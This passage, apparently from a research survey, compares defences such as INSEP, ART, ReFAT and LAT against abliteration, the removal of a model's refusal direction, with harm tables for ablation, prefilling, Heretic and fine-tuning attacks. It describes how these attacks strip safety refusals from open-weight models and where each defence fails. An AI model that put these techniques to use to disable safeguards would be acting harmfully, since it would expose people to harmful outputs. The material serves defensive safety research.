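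These gains took very little training. The Gemma model trained for 200 steps on batches of 4, and the Llama model for 1,000 steps. On Gemma, however, refusals of ordinary Alpaca instructions rose from 0% to 11%, which is a lot for a dataset with few risky-looking requests. Refusals also rose when ART was added to SEAM, from 3% to 9%, but fell from 13.5% to 5% when it was added to TAR. The similarity of the replies to reference answers changed little. Kuo and colleagues give these figures only for Gemma, so ART's side effects on Llama are unknown. They conclude that none of the defences makes an attacked model behave as it would without the attack, and they expect lasting protection to require removing the harmful knowledge itself.

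### Making the direction a poor target

Brugere and colleagues object to DeepRefusal on the grounds that an attacker can estimate the refusal direction again. The same objection applies to ART, because it leaves harmful and harmless activations far apart along that direction. Other defences try to disrupt the attacker's measurement of the direction without training against an adversary. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (AMRA), edits the weights by formula so that layers write random stand-ins for the refusal signal, which later layers can still read. This defence helps only if the original weights were never public. Muhamed and colleagues add a strong decoy signal at right angles to the refusal direction so that attackers remove the decoy instead. They simulate ablation while tuning the decoy, but an attacker who kept re-estimating the direction still succeeded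 up to 65% of the time on Llama-3-8B.

INSEP reduces the real signal instead of disguising it. With A the harmful prompts, B the harmless ones and r the refusal direction, as before, let p = rᵀh be an activation's position along r. The separability at one layer is

d = (E_A[p] − E_B[p])² / (Var_A[p] + Var_B[p])

where E is the average over a set and Var is the variance. If harmful prompts average 4 along r, harmless ones average 0, and both variances are 1, then d = 16/2 = 8. If training moves the harmful average down to 1, then d = 1/2 = 0.5, and the two groups overlap heavily.

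Halving all activations would not change d, because the squared gap and the variances would both fall to a quarter of their original values. Spreading out the activations within each group would lower d. With averages of 4 and 0 and variances of 16, d is also 0.5. The model can therefore lower d by bringing the averages together, making each group more varied along r, or both.

### Why erasing the concept would erase refusal

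Some existing methods make two classes inseparable. LEACE, for example, changes activations as little as possible while ensuring that no linear classifier can tell the classes apart. Brugere and colleagues reject this approach because it would remove refusal along with the signal. A chat model refuses some requests and answers others because its later layers receive information that distinguishes them. If the defender deletes that information, the model has to treat both kinds of request alike. Abliteration is itself a crude form of erasure, so a defender who erased the concept would remove refusal just as the attacker does.

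INSEP therefore reduces the separation gradually and makes the model keep its behaviour as it does so. The loss, with the default weights, is

L = 4d/d₀ + 4R + 2C + 2P

where d₀ is the separability before training. In the example above, the first term would fall from 4 to 0.25. R is small when the model still gives the original model's refusals to harmful prompts, and C is small when it still gives the original answers to harmless ones. P is small when it refuses even after a compliant opening, which the trainer draws at random from 86. Brugere and colleagues leave out harmful prompts that the original model answered and harmless ones that it refused, so the model does not learn to repeat those mistakes.

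By default, d is the largest separability across layers at that step. Training lasts 150 steps and updates low-rank adapters on the matrices that write to the residual stream. At every step, the trainer recomputes r from the current prompts and treats it as fixed while calculating the gradient.

### An adversary that chooses prompts

The adversaries in the earlier methods disturb activations, and ART's edits weights. INSEP's adversary does neither. It chooses which prompts the model trains on.

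Each step begins with 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, from which the adversary picks the 64 of each kind that are easiest to separate. In a space of thousands of dimensions, some direction will perfectly separate almost any 256 points, so a direction that separates the prompts may not be meaningful. The adversary therefore rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then uses the axis along which the harmful prompts lie farthest from the harmless average.

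Suppose four harmful prompts sit at 2, 5, 6 and 9 on this axis and four harmless ones at −1, 0, 1 and 4, and the adversary must choose two of each. The most extreme choice, 6 and 9 against −1 and 0, gives a separability of 64/2.5 = 25.6. Choosing 5 and 6 against −1 and 0 gives 36/0.5 = 72, because the harmful pair is much more compact, although it is closer to the harmless pair. The adversary therefore favors compact groups that are far apart over outliers.

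The best choice always consists of neighbouring points. When choosing 64 of 128 prompts in each class, there are only 65 possible runs of neighbours per class, so checking 65 × 65 = 4,225 pairs of runs finds the exact optimum. Without this shortcut, there would be about 10³⁷ subsets to check per class.

### What happens to the activations

Brugere and colleagues measured the result on layer 8 of Llama-3.2-1B, using prompts that were not used to estimate the directions. AUC is the chance that a random harmful prompt lies farther along a direction than a random harmless one, so 0.5 means no separation. The "whitened" direction is the one that best separates the classes after adjusting for differences in spread. Harm is an automated grader's average score, from 0 to 1, after an attacker removes the given direction.

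| Measure | Undefended | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance between the averages | 5.06 | 0.05 |
| AUC along the refusal direction | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| AUC along the whitened direction | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Harm after removing the refusal direction | 0.540 | 0.032 |
| Harm after removing the whitened direction | 0.395 | 0.036 |

The refusal direction no longer separates harmful from harmless prompts, but another direction separates them almost perfectly. This can happen because the refusal direction is a difference in means, which ignores spread. For example, suppose the two classes differ by 0.3 on average on one coordinate, with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.1 on an unrelated coordinate, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. The difference in means points mostly along the first coordinate and has a separability of about 0.06, compared with 50 along the second coordinate.

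An attacker could look for that better direction, but removing it from the INSEP model did no more harm than removing the usual one. Brugere and colleagues note that the better direction already separates the prompts at the first layer of the untrained model, so it probably reflects what a request is about rather than the decision to refuse. This also means a classifier reading the activations could still detect harmful requests after INSEP. Training for 900 steps instead of 150 did not change that.

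They also estimated the attacker's direction from a set of prompts that INSEP had not trained on. This direction captured some of the difference between the classes, with a higher AUC of 0.65, but harm after removing it was still only 0.033, compared with 0.489 for the undefended model.

Another measurement suggests that INSEP protects the model less by making the refusal direction hard to find than by making refusal stop depending on it. Brugere and colleagues estimated the direction from separate sets of 300 prompts per class. The estimates had an average cosine with one another of 0.99 for the undefended model and about 0.8 after INSEP. Unrelated directions in a space of about 2,000 dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so an attacker still finds roughly the same direction each time. Brugere and colleagues do not identify what refusal depends on instead.

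### What each part of INSEP contributes

Brugere and colleagues retrained INSEP on Qwen2.5-7B with parts removed, three times for each version, to separate the effects of the loss terms. Heretic is an automated abliteration tool that searches for the most effective layers and strengths. The three attack columns give harm scores from 0 to 1, and the last two columns give percentages of replies.

| Version | Ablation | Heretic | Prefilling | Harmless requests not refused | Coherent replies |
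|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended model | 0.801 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 94.9 | 99.0 |
| Full INSEP | 0.052 | 0.076 | 0.022 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| Random prompts, no adversary | 0.110 | 0.066 | 0.027 | 93.4 | 99.3 |
| No refusal term (R) | 0.263 | 0.156 | 0.008 | 93.7 | 99.1 |
| No prefilling term (P) | 0.270 | 0.181 | 0.062 | 94.1 | 99.6 |
| No separability term (d) | 0.381 | 0.439 | 0.010 | 95.2 | 99.6 |
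| No compliance term (C) | 0.030 | 0.063 | 0.010 | 70.8 | 58.7 |

The separability term matters most for resisting abliteration, as intended, but without it harm under ablation still falls from 0.801 to 0.381, more than half of the full improvement. Training a model to repeat its own refusals, including after compliant openings, evidently makes refusal much harder to remove even when no term in the loss involves the refusal direction. The refusal and prefilling terms also contribute to this resistance, as their rows in the table show.

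Removing the compliance term gives the lowest harm under ablation, so this version would rank best if harm were the only measure. But the model then refuses almost three in ten harmless requests, and more than 40% of its replies are incoherent. Some models trained with LAT failed in the same way.

The adversary contributes little. Using random prompts instead roughly doubles the harm under ablation, but from a very low level, and makes no difference under Heretic. On Brugere and colleagues' combined measure of safety and usefulness, full INSEP scored 0.878 and the version with random prompts scored 0.856, with standard errors of 0.010 and 0.013. Differences under Heretic are also noisy, since full INSEP scored 0.076 under this attack in this comparison but 0.171 in the main evaluation.

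Brugere and colleagues also replaced the adversary's prompts with random ones while the separability term was switched off, reasoning that the adversary's choices would still affect training. In their published algorithm, however, the chosen prompts affect only the separability term, so the choice should make no difference when that term is off. Consistent with this, the combined scores were 0.705 with the adversary's prompts and 0.692 with random ones, a difference within the noise.

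### The training data

INSEP uses 1,627 harmful prompts from three public collections. Paraphrases and translations into other languages and back bring the total to 5,056. The harmless prompts come from Alpaca. Brugere and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B to compare these sets with WildJailbreak, which has about 50,000 prompts of each kind. They define safety as 1 minus average harm, and helpfulness as the share of harmless but risky-looking requests that the model does not refuse. All the figures here use an approximate version of the adversary.

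| Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three collections | Alpaca | 0.806 | 0.894 |
| Three collections, extended | Alpaca | 0.813 | 0.899 |
| WildJailbreak | Alpaca | 0.821 | 0.772 |
| WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak | 0.788 | 0.774 |

Using thirty times as many harmful prompts barely improved safety and increased refusals of harmless requests. The paraphrases and translations made hardly any difference. On the Alpaca combinations, safety was slightly lower with the exact adversary than with the approximate one (0.783 against 0.813 for the extended set). This is further evidence that INSEP's success does not depend on finding the hardest prompts. Brugere and colleagues suggest that the approximate version may benefit from choosing its harmless prompts at random, since this exposes the model to more variety.

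### Attacks that INSEP may not withstand

INSEP reduces separability at the last token of the prompt, but an attacker can estimate the refusal direction at an earlier token. On Llama-3.2-1B, harm after ablation was 0.039 when the direction was estimated at the last token and 0.128 when it was estimated at the token before it. When attackers could search over layers, the last five positions and three kinds of abliteration, the highest harm was 0.328, compared with 0.795 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced this to 0.133 but took 500 steps instead of 150.

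The most serious gap is that Brugere and colleagues did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model. All their attacks that edit the weights start from activations on harmful and harmless prompts, mostly from the same collections that INSEP trained on. An attacker could instead use gradient search to find a direction that controls refusal, whether or not it separates harmful from harmless prompts, as Coalson and Hong did with some success against DeepRefusal. INSEP may be more exposed to this attack than DeepRefusal, because its training never removes a direction and so never requires the model to refuse without one. But it might be less exposed if refusal now depends on many directions at once.

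Brugere and colleagues acknowledge that refusal may involve several dimensions, while INSEP works on one direction at a time. Its repeated steps can address different directions in turn, but they think it would be better to reduce separability along several axes at once. They have not tried this. They also expect attackers to develop weight edits based on nonlinear estimates of refusal. A defence built on averages and variances offers no assurance against such edits.

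INSEP does not protect against fine-tuning either. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, the INSEP model's harm score was 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. ART has the same weakness, which Kuo and colleagues addressed by adding ART to TAR. No one has yet reported results for INSEP combined with a fine-tuning defence.

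## Seven defences under the same tests

Brugere and colleagues ran the broadest side-by-side test of these defences so far. They applied INSEP and six other defences separately to eight chat models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, then attacked every trained model in five ways. Three of the other defences (ReFAT, ART and AMRA) target abliteration or ablation. The rest are LAT, the fine-tuning defence Booster, and representation rerouting (RR), also called CircuitBreaker.

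Four of the attacks edit the weights, and the fifth is prefilling. Plain ablation removes the difference in means at every layer. Affine concept editing (ACE) removes the same kind of direction but adds an offset. SOM ablation finds a set of local directions with a self-organising map, a clustering method, and removes them all. Heretic tries 200 combinations of layer, strength and number of directions.

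The researchers trained each defence three times per model. For the first three attacks, they also drew the attacker's prompts three times, which gives nine measurements per attack. Heretic and prefilling have three measurements each. The effect of an unlucky training run can therefore be distinguished from that of an unlucky choice of attack prompts, which was not possible in earlier studies of these defences.

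### Why low harm alone misleads

The harm classifier gives a low score to a refusal, but also to gibberish or an evasive non-answer. Brugere and colleagues therefore rank the defences by a composite:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / original MMLU)

Here harm is the average over the five attacks, coherence is the share of replies that are well formed, and directness is the share that try to answer the question. Because the formula takes the lowest of the three quality scores, a low refusal rate cannot make up for incoherent replies.

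LAT on Llama-3.2-1B shows why this matters. The most effective weight edit got a harm score of only 0.004 out of these models, which would be the best result in the whole comparison. But under that attack they refused every harmless request too. In the main results, they refused 87% of harmless but risky-looking requests and their MMLU score fell from 0.467 to 0.309. With an average harm of 0.003, the composite is

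0.997 × 0.132 × (0.309 / 0.467) = 0.087

compared with 0.376 for the undefended model. AMRA on Gemma-2-2B is a similar case, with an average harm of 0.007 but only 17% of replies addressing the question.

### Results across eight models

The worst-case composite in the table replaces average harm with harm under the most effective attack. This is closer to what someone with the weights can achieve, since they can try all five attacks. The figures for AMRA cover seven models because AMRA does not work on Phi-4's architecture.

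| Defence | Mean composite | Worst-case composite | Models on which the mean composite is below the undefended model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 | 0 |
| RR | 0.563 | 0.323 | 3 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 | 2 |
| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 | 2 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 | 3 |
| Undefended | 0.469 | 0.170 | – |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 | 5 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 | 4 |

INSEP leads by a large margin. It has the highest mean composite on all eight models and the highest worst-case composite on every model except Mistral-7B, where RR scores slightly higher.

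The order of the other defences is much less certain. Without Llama-3.2-1B, LAT would average 0.578 and come second. RR's average combines four models that it changed with four (both Qwen models, Gemma-2-2B and OLMo-2-1B) on which the training seems to have had almost no effect. On those four, its harm scores are within about 0.07 of the undefended model's under every attack.

ReFAT's position also depends on the measure. It is worse than no defence on five models by mean composite, but better than no defence on seven by worst-case composite. This is because ReFAT lowers the average harm score under Heretic, the strongest attack, from 0.820 to 0.704, but does worse than no defence under the four milder attacks. An attacker with the weights would use the strongest attack, so "worse than nothing" is too harsh a summary for that threat, although a harm score of 0.704 still means little protection.

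### Qwen2.5-7B, test by test

The first five columns give harm scores. The quality column gives the lowest of coherence, directness and 1 minus over-refusal.

| Defence | Ablation | ACE | SOM | Heretic | Prefilling | Quality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.076 | 0.171 | 0.022 | 0.936 | 0.864 |
| ART | 0.160 | 0.374 | 0.321 | 0.598 | 0.302 | 0.942 | 0.607 |
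| Booster | 0.432 | 0.171 | 0.335 | 0.770 | 0.200 | 0.949 | 0.551 |
| LAT | 0.608 | 0.109 | 0.192 | 0.862 | 0.002 | 0.833 | 0.517 |
| Undefended | 0.801 | 0.576 | 0.197 | 0.847 | 0.101 | 0.949 | 0.471 |
| RR | 0.797 | 0.582 | 0.198 | 0.909 | 0.098 | 0.950 | 0.459 |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 0.046 | 0.064 | 0.048 | 0.117 | 0.527 | 0.416 |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 0.769 | 0.604 | 0.847 | 0.528 | 0.961 | 0.291 |

ART looks strong under plain ablation, with harm down from 0.801 to 0.160, but Heretic raises it to 0.598. ART trains against edits to one layer at a time, while Heretic can choose layers and strengths not covered in ART's training.

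SOM ablation is a weak attack on the undefended model, yet ART, Booster and ReFAT all do worse under it than no defence. The same happens with prefilling. ART's rise from 0.101 to 0.302 under prefilling is surprising because Kuo and colleagues found that ART weakened attacks combining abliteration with prefilling on Gemma-3-1B. However, they tested a different attack on a different model, and Brugere and colleagues trained adapters, whereas the original method updates all the weights.

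AMRA withstands every weight edit, but only about half of its replies are coherent. Its composite also varies widely between training runs, with a standard error of 0.197.

LAT has the most uneven results. It stops nearly all prefilling attacks and resists ACE, but plain ablation and Heretic still work against it. Testing LAT with only one of these attacks could therefore make it look much stronger or weaker than it is.

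### Tuning and missing competitors

Brugere and colleagues developed INSEP, the winning method, and gave it some advantages. They chose its training data by comparing several sets on Llama-3.2-1B under their own attacks. They mostly ran the other defences at their published settings, though they searched over learning rates for ART on two models. Published settings do not always fit a new model. LAT's put the adversary at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, but Llama-3.2-1B, the model on which LAT failed most badly, has only 16 layers. The researchers do not explain how they adapted the settings.

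They did test whether tuning would change the ranking on Qwen2.5-7B, running 100 trials each for INSEP and four other defences. They chose three finalists per method using a score that took less compute. The best finalist's composite score was 0.949 for INSEP, 0.763 for RR, 0.743 for AMRA, 0.730 for ART and 0.398 for ReFAT. RR and AMRA each gained more than 0.3 over their default settings, so the default comparison understates both. Each result comes from a single training run, which matters most for AMRA because its results vary so much.

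The published figures also allow a worst-case comparison, which ranks the finalists differently. The best RR finalist had a harm score of 0.824 under plain ablation, so its worst-case composite is about 0.16. AMRA's harm score never exceeded 0.025 under any attack, so its worst-case composite is about 0.73. INSEP's three finalists have worst-case composites of about 0.63, 0.66 and 0.93. On this model, a tuned AMRA is therefore a serious competitor to INSEP, provided the original weights were never public.

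Heretic can also miss an easy attack. On the tuned RR model, which plain ablation broke, its search reached a harm score of only 0.011. The most harm that any of these five attacks produced is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker could cause.

A more important gap is that Brugere and colleagues did not test DeepRefusal, even though Xie and colleagues have released its code. Among methods that ablate activations during training, DeepRefusal has the best published results against ablation. INSEP ranked first only among the defences that Brugere and colleagues tested.

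### Why ReFAT did so badly

Yu and colleagues reported that ReFAT cut the success of ablation by at least three-quarters on all three of their models. In the common test, however, average harm under plain ablation rose from 0.455 to 0.643. At least six differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

The shared test takes the direction from the most effective layer and removes it everywhere, which is a stronger attack than the one in the ReFAT paper. This can explain why ReFAT gives little protection, but not why it does worse than the undefended model under the same attack, or why prefilling, which removes no direction, became five times as harmful on Qwen2.5-7B.

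The judge and test questions also differ between studies, but each study used the same ones for its undefended and defended models, so these differences are unlikely to reverse the effect.

None of the eight base models in the common test is among the three that Yu and colleagues used. The closest match is Mistral-7B, but the common test used version 0.3 and they used version 0.2. ReFAT helped on Mistral under all five attacks, but it cut harm under plain ablation only from 0.720 to 0.588. The choice of models may explain why ReFAT's effect changes sign on some of them, but it probably doesn't explain why the effect is so small on Mistral.

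The tuning search varied how often ReFAT ablates, at how many layers and how strongly, as well as the number of prompts used to compute each direction and the adapter size. The best result, 0.398, was still below the undefended model's 0.503 in that comparison, so a bad choice of these settings is not the main problem. The search did not vary the learning rate or the training data.

The retrained version was trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels, instead of the original training data. If the answers paired with harmful requests were weaker refusals, training on them could have damaged the models' existing refusals.

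There are signs of such damage. ReFAT improved the mean composite only on the three models with the lowest undefended scores. Its scores ranged from 0.292 to 0.512, a narrower range than the undefended models' 0.251 to 0.660, as if the training had made both good and bad refusal behaviour mediocre. On Phi-4, where ReFAT lowered the composite the most, refusals of harmless requests also fell, from 10.3% to 4.3%, which suggests that the model had become more compliant in general.

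Brugere and colleagues wrote their own code from a paper that leaves some details of the ablation open. Their poor result came after the failed reproduction by Coalson and Hong and the failure of the DeepRefusal variant with changing directions. These can't be counted as three independent failures of the same method, because each group may have built something different from the original.

The results cannot distinguish between the last two explanations. Measuring harm scores without any attack would have helped, as would training a model on the same data with no ablation. If that model were also less safe than the undefended model, the data would be the cause.

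Trained ReFAT weights for Llama-3-8B-Instruct are public, so a more direct test would be to run the common test's ablation attacks on them. That would show whether the original method or the reproduction is at fault. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked these weights in nine ways, but eight of the attacks retrain them and the ninth perturbs internal representations without targeting refusal. For now, the common test is good evidence that ReFAT is hard to reproduce and weaker evidence that it does not work.

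### Prefilling and ablation across studies

LAT's uneven results on Qwen2.5-7B match what Xie and colleagues found on Llama-3-8B, where prefilling never succeeded against LAT but ablation succeeded 91.0% of the time. This suggests that gradient search protects against prefilling and training under ablation protects against ablation. In the table, the Llama-3-8B rows give attack success rates in percent from Xie and colleagues, and the other rows give harm scores from Brugere and colleagues, multiplied by 100.

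| Training | Model | Prefilling, before → after | Ablation, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | Llama-3-8B | 86.8 → 0.0 | 92.5 → 91.0 |
| LAT | Average of eight | 33.9 → 0.3 | 45.5 → 43.6 |
| Harmful openings, no adversary | Llama-3-8B | 86.8 → 3.0 | 92.5 → 77.7 |
| DeepRefusal without openings | Llama-3-8B | 86.8 → 83.7 | 92.5 → 0.0 |
| ART | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 → 30.2 | 80.1 → 16.0 |
| ART | Average of eight | 33.9 → 28.6 | 45.5 → 36.8 |
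| INSEP without its prefilling term | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.1 → 6.2 | 80.1 → 27.0 |
| ReFAT | Average of eight | 33.9 → 50.3 | 45.5 → 64.3 |

Strong evidence supports the first half of the pattern for LAT. LAT's harm score under prefilling is at most 0.008 on all eight models, but under plain ablation it gives almost no protection on average. Brugere and colleagues trained 24 new models, so their eight-model result is more informative than several earlier results on Llama-3-8B, which may all come from the same released LAT model.

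But gradient search may not be the cause of LAT's resistance to prefilling. On Llama-3-8B, refusal training with harmful openings and no adversary gives nearly the same result as LAT. LAT's loss includes a term that makes harmful answers unlikely. If that term applies to each token given the ones before it, it also trains the model not to continue a harmful answer that has already begun. This could produce the resistance even without the search. Training a model with LAT's loss but no disturbance would test this, and neither study includes such a run.

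LAT's weakness to ablation has exceptions too. Across the eight models, LAT cut average harm from 0.462 to 0.043 under ACE and from 0.418 to 0.139 under SOM ablation, although both attacks remove refusal directions. Part of the drop may not reflect better defence, since a model also scores low on harm when the attack's edit makes it produce nonsense.

Under plain ablation, the average combines opposite effects. Harm fell clearly on Qwen2.5-7B and both OLMo-2 models but rose on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-14B and especially Phi-4, where it went from 0.097 to 0.565. Abbas and colleagues found that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions, which gives an attacker a more effective direction to remove. That could explain the rise on Phi-4, but LAT evidently does not have this effect on every model.

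Only DeepRefusal without its harmful openings clearly shows the reverse, resisting ablation but not prefilling. ART shows this pattern on Qwen2.5-7B but not on average. The retrained ReFAT resists neither attack. INSEP without its prefilling term resists both fairly well, perhaps because it still trains the model to repeat its original refusals.

The examples a model trains on predict which attacks it withstands better than the type of adversary does. A model tends to withstand a compliant opening if its training included harmful answers that it had to break off or avoid. It tends to withstand ablation if it had to refuse during training without the direction that the attacker later removes. DeepRefusal trains on both kinds of example and withstands both attacks on Llama-3-8B. In the common test, the three guided methods ranked first, third and seventh of eight entries by mean composite,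 and LAT ranked fourth, so knowing the mechanism does not guarantee a good defence.

### Jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning

The common test contains no jailbreak prompts, the only option for attackers without the weights. Coalson and Hong ran six prompt attacks, including GCG, PAIR and one that reverses the word order, on five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. They were promoting their own method but had no stake in how LAT and DeepRefusal compared. The attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against LAT and 3.3% against DeepRefusal, down from about 28% without a defence.

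The difference comes from Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B. On the other three models, the two defences are both at about 2%. They also reduced helpfulness by similar amounts. The defended models answered 61% and 60% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 92% for the original models. Gradient search and ablation of a known direction therefore perform about equally well against jailbreak prompts, and the choice between them matters mainly when the attacker can edit the model.

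An attacker who can edit the model can also retrain it, and all seven defences fail against retraining. In Brugere and colleagues' 100-step fine-tuning test on Llama-3.2-1B, every defence ended within 0.07 of the undefended model's harm score of 0.727. Four did worse than no defence, including Booster, which was designed to resist this attack. LAT had the highest harm score, 0.790, even though its models had refused nearly everything before fine-tuning, so blanket refusal is easy to train away.

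Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of the composite because it does not distinguish between the defences. That is reasonable for ranking methods against abliteration, but a developer deciding whether to release a model's weights needs to know that a short training run would undo any of these defences.

Hossain and colleagues reached the same conclusion with more thorough attacks. They gave each of nine attacks 40 trials per model and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. All 21 models in their main comparison, including the released ReFAT, LAT and RR versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reached a harm score above 0.74 under at least one attack. The fine-tuning defence TAR reduced the model's highest harm score by 0.12, but it also reduced the MMLU-Pro score before any attack from about 0.45 to 0.18.

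## What a single refusal direction leaves out

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART remove one estimated direction at a time, and INSEP reduces the separation along a single direction. If refusal also involves something outside that direction, a model trained this way could learn to depend on whatever the trainer left in place.

### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient instead of averaging activations. A vector qualified if adding it made refusal likelier, and if removing it made the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones. They then looked for whole regions of such vectors. Given perpendicular vectors b₁, …, b_N of length 1, the region is the cone

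λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

and every vector in the cone should control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest vectors in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, but less so in larger Qwen models. Larger models may simply have more room, since an activation has 5,120 entries in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

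A model can have a refusal cone even if it has only one refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's position along w = (0.6, 0.8) is above 7, and a harmful request produces (6, 8), at position 10. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 8), at position 6.4, and removing (0, 1) leaves (6, 0), at position 3.6. Either removal stops the refusal, and so does removing any direction between the two, so this single signal produces a two-dimensional cone. A single signal is a less plausible explanation for a five-dimensional cone, because removing one of five perpendicular directions at equal angles to w would leave 80% of the signal.

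Wollschläger and colleagues also point out that perpendicular directions can affect each other. When they removed either the difference in means or a direction perpendicular to it, the other became weaker in later layers. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, under which removing one direction must not change the cosine between the activations and the other direction at any layer. Several refusal directions came close to meeting it, though each new one controlled refusal less well than the last. On Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more of them together disabled refusal more thoroughly than removing the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers did not improve on removing just one.

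This is the best evidence that refusal has several parts, but the condition tests only how strongly each direction is present. Later layers could still add the directions up into one decision, as in the example with w. The search also used the same target replies for every direction. Wollschläger and colleagues list this as a limitation because it may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

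Several inputs to one decision can matter as much to a trainer as several separate decisions, if prompts can influence those inputs. Prompts can suppress at least one of the independent directions. The researchers optimised adversarial suffixes partly for this purpose, and the suffixes suppressed the direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time. Ordinary jailbreaks, which aren't explicitly optimised to suppress the direction, may not work this way.

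### Features that act as backups

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) searched such dictionaries for the features behind refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Across 861 harmful prompts, they found 2,538 features for Gemma and 110 for Llama whose removal could turn refusals into harmful answers.

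Many of these features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts in question but still affected the results. When Prakash and colleagues removed only the active features, the number of prompts that got a harmful answer fell from about 600 to 372 on Llama and from about 280 to 103 on Gemma. They conclude that some features stay dormant until others are removed and then take over, which they call a hydra effect.

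Backups of this kind differ from the independent directions described by Wollschläger and colleagues. Removing any one of those directions stops a good share of refusals, so refusal seems to depend on each of them to some extent. By definition, refusal depends on a backup only after another part fails. The same model could have both.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about refusal outside the known direction, because the search began with features that point roughly along it. Some of the redundancy may also come from the dictionary rather than the model. If two features describe nearly the same direction, removing one can make the other activate even though the model has no backup mechanism. And most of the features seemed to concern programming constructs and punctuation, so it is hard to tell what they contribute to refusal.

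### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Refusing a harmful request involves recognising the harm and then declining to answer. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a different direction for each. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting tokens that close the user's turn. Requests group by whether they are harmful at the earlier token, and by whether the model will refuse them at the later one. Harmful requests that the model will answer are therefore grouped with harmless ones at the later token.

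Steering along either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions differ. The forum post about the work, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, describes a test that distinguishes them. The researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

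The first result is convincing, because a vector that only triggered refusals would be unlikely to produce "Certainly". The second is weaker. When a reader of the post asked what "refusal" meant in this test, the researchers replied that they had counted "No" as the refusal, but "No" is also the correct answer for a harmless request. Steering towards refusal could produce "No" by making negative words more likely, whether or not it changed the model's judgement of harm.

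Other evidence supports the view that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, and that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changes this representation. A detector that uses the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of prompts that use persuasion to get a harmful answer, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content. Harmfulness directions also vary more across types of risk than refusal directions do.

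This may explain what models learn from ReFAT and DeepRefusal. If training removes the refusal signal but leaves the judgement of harm, the model can learn to refuse by using that judgement directly. *HARC* (2026) pursues the same goal by fine-tuning a model so that the two directions work together, without removing anything.

### One control for many kinds of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) partly defend the single direction in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B-Chat. Besides harmful requests, the categories included incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities, and questions that treat the model as a person. On Gemma, directions from two different categories typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were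 almost perpendicular. Two estimates for the same category had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95, so sampling noise does not explain the differences.

Yet steering more strongly along nearly any of these directions made the models refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones, until they refused almost everything. The choice of direction mainly changed how they refused. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for incomplete questions replied "I'm not sure what you mean", while most safety directions produced moral or legal objections.

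Some of this similarity comes from steering so strongly. On Gemma, the reported strength made the model refuse at least 92% of both harmful and harmless requests, and at that level all effective vectors look alike. Still, steering with randomly chosen dictionary features had a much weaker effect, so strong steering doesn't always lead to refusal.

Directions differ more in their effects when they are removed than when they are used for steering. Removing a direction computed from one category stopped at most 14.1% of refusals on Gemma and 39.1% on Llama, though one direction reached 73.5% on Qwen. Removing a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories stopped 81.1% on Gemma, 69.5% on Llama and 87.1% on Qwen. The low figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that refusals of harmful requests collapse after a safety direction is removed.

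A simple model can reconcile the steering and removal results. In it, each category's direction is the sum of a part shared by all categories and a part of its own, and all these parts are perpendicular to one another. If two such directions have a cosine of 0.5, the shared part accounts for half of each one's squared length, and removing either direction takes out half of any signal along the shared part. Averaging the 11 directions keeps the shared part and shrinks the others, so removing the average takes out 11/12 of that signal, or about 92%. In steering, a trainer can make up for an imperfect direction by adding more of it, about 1.4 times as much for a single category's direction, but removal allows no such adjustment. Consistent with this model, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and found a small core of features common to all categories and a long tail of features for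 particular topics and styles.

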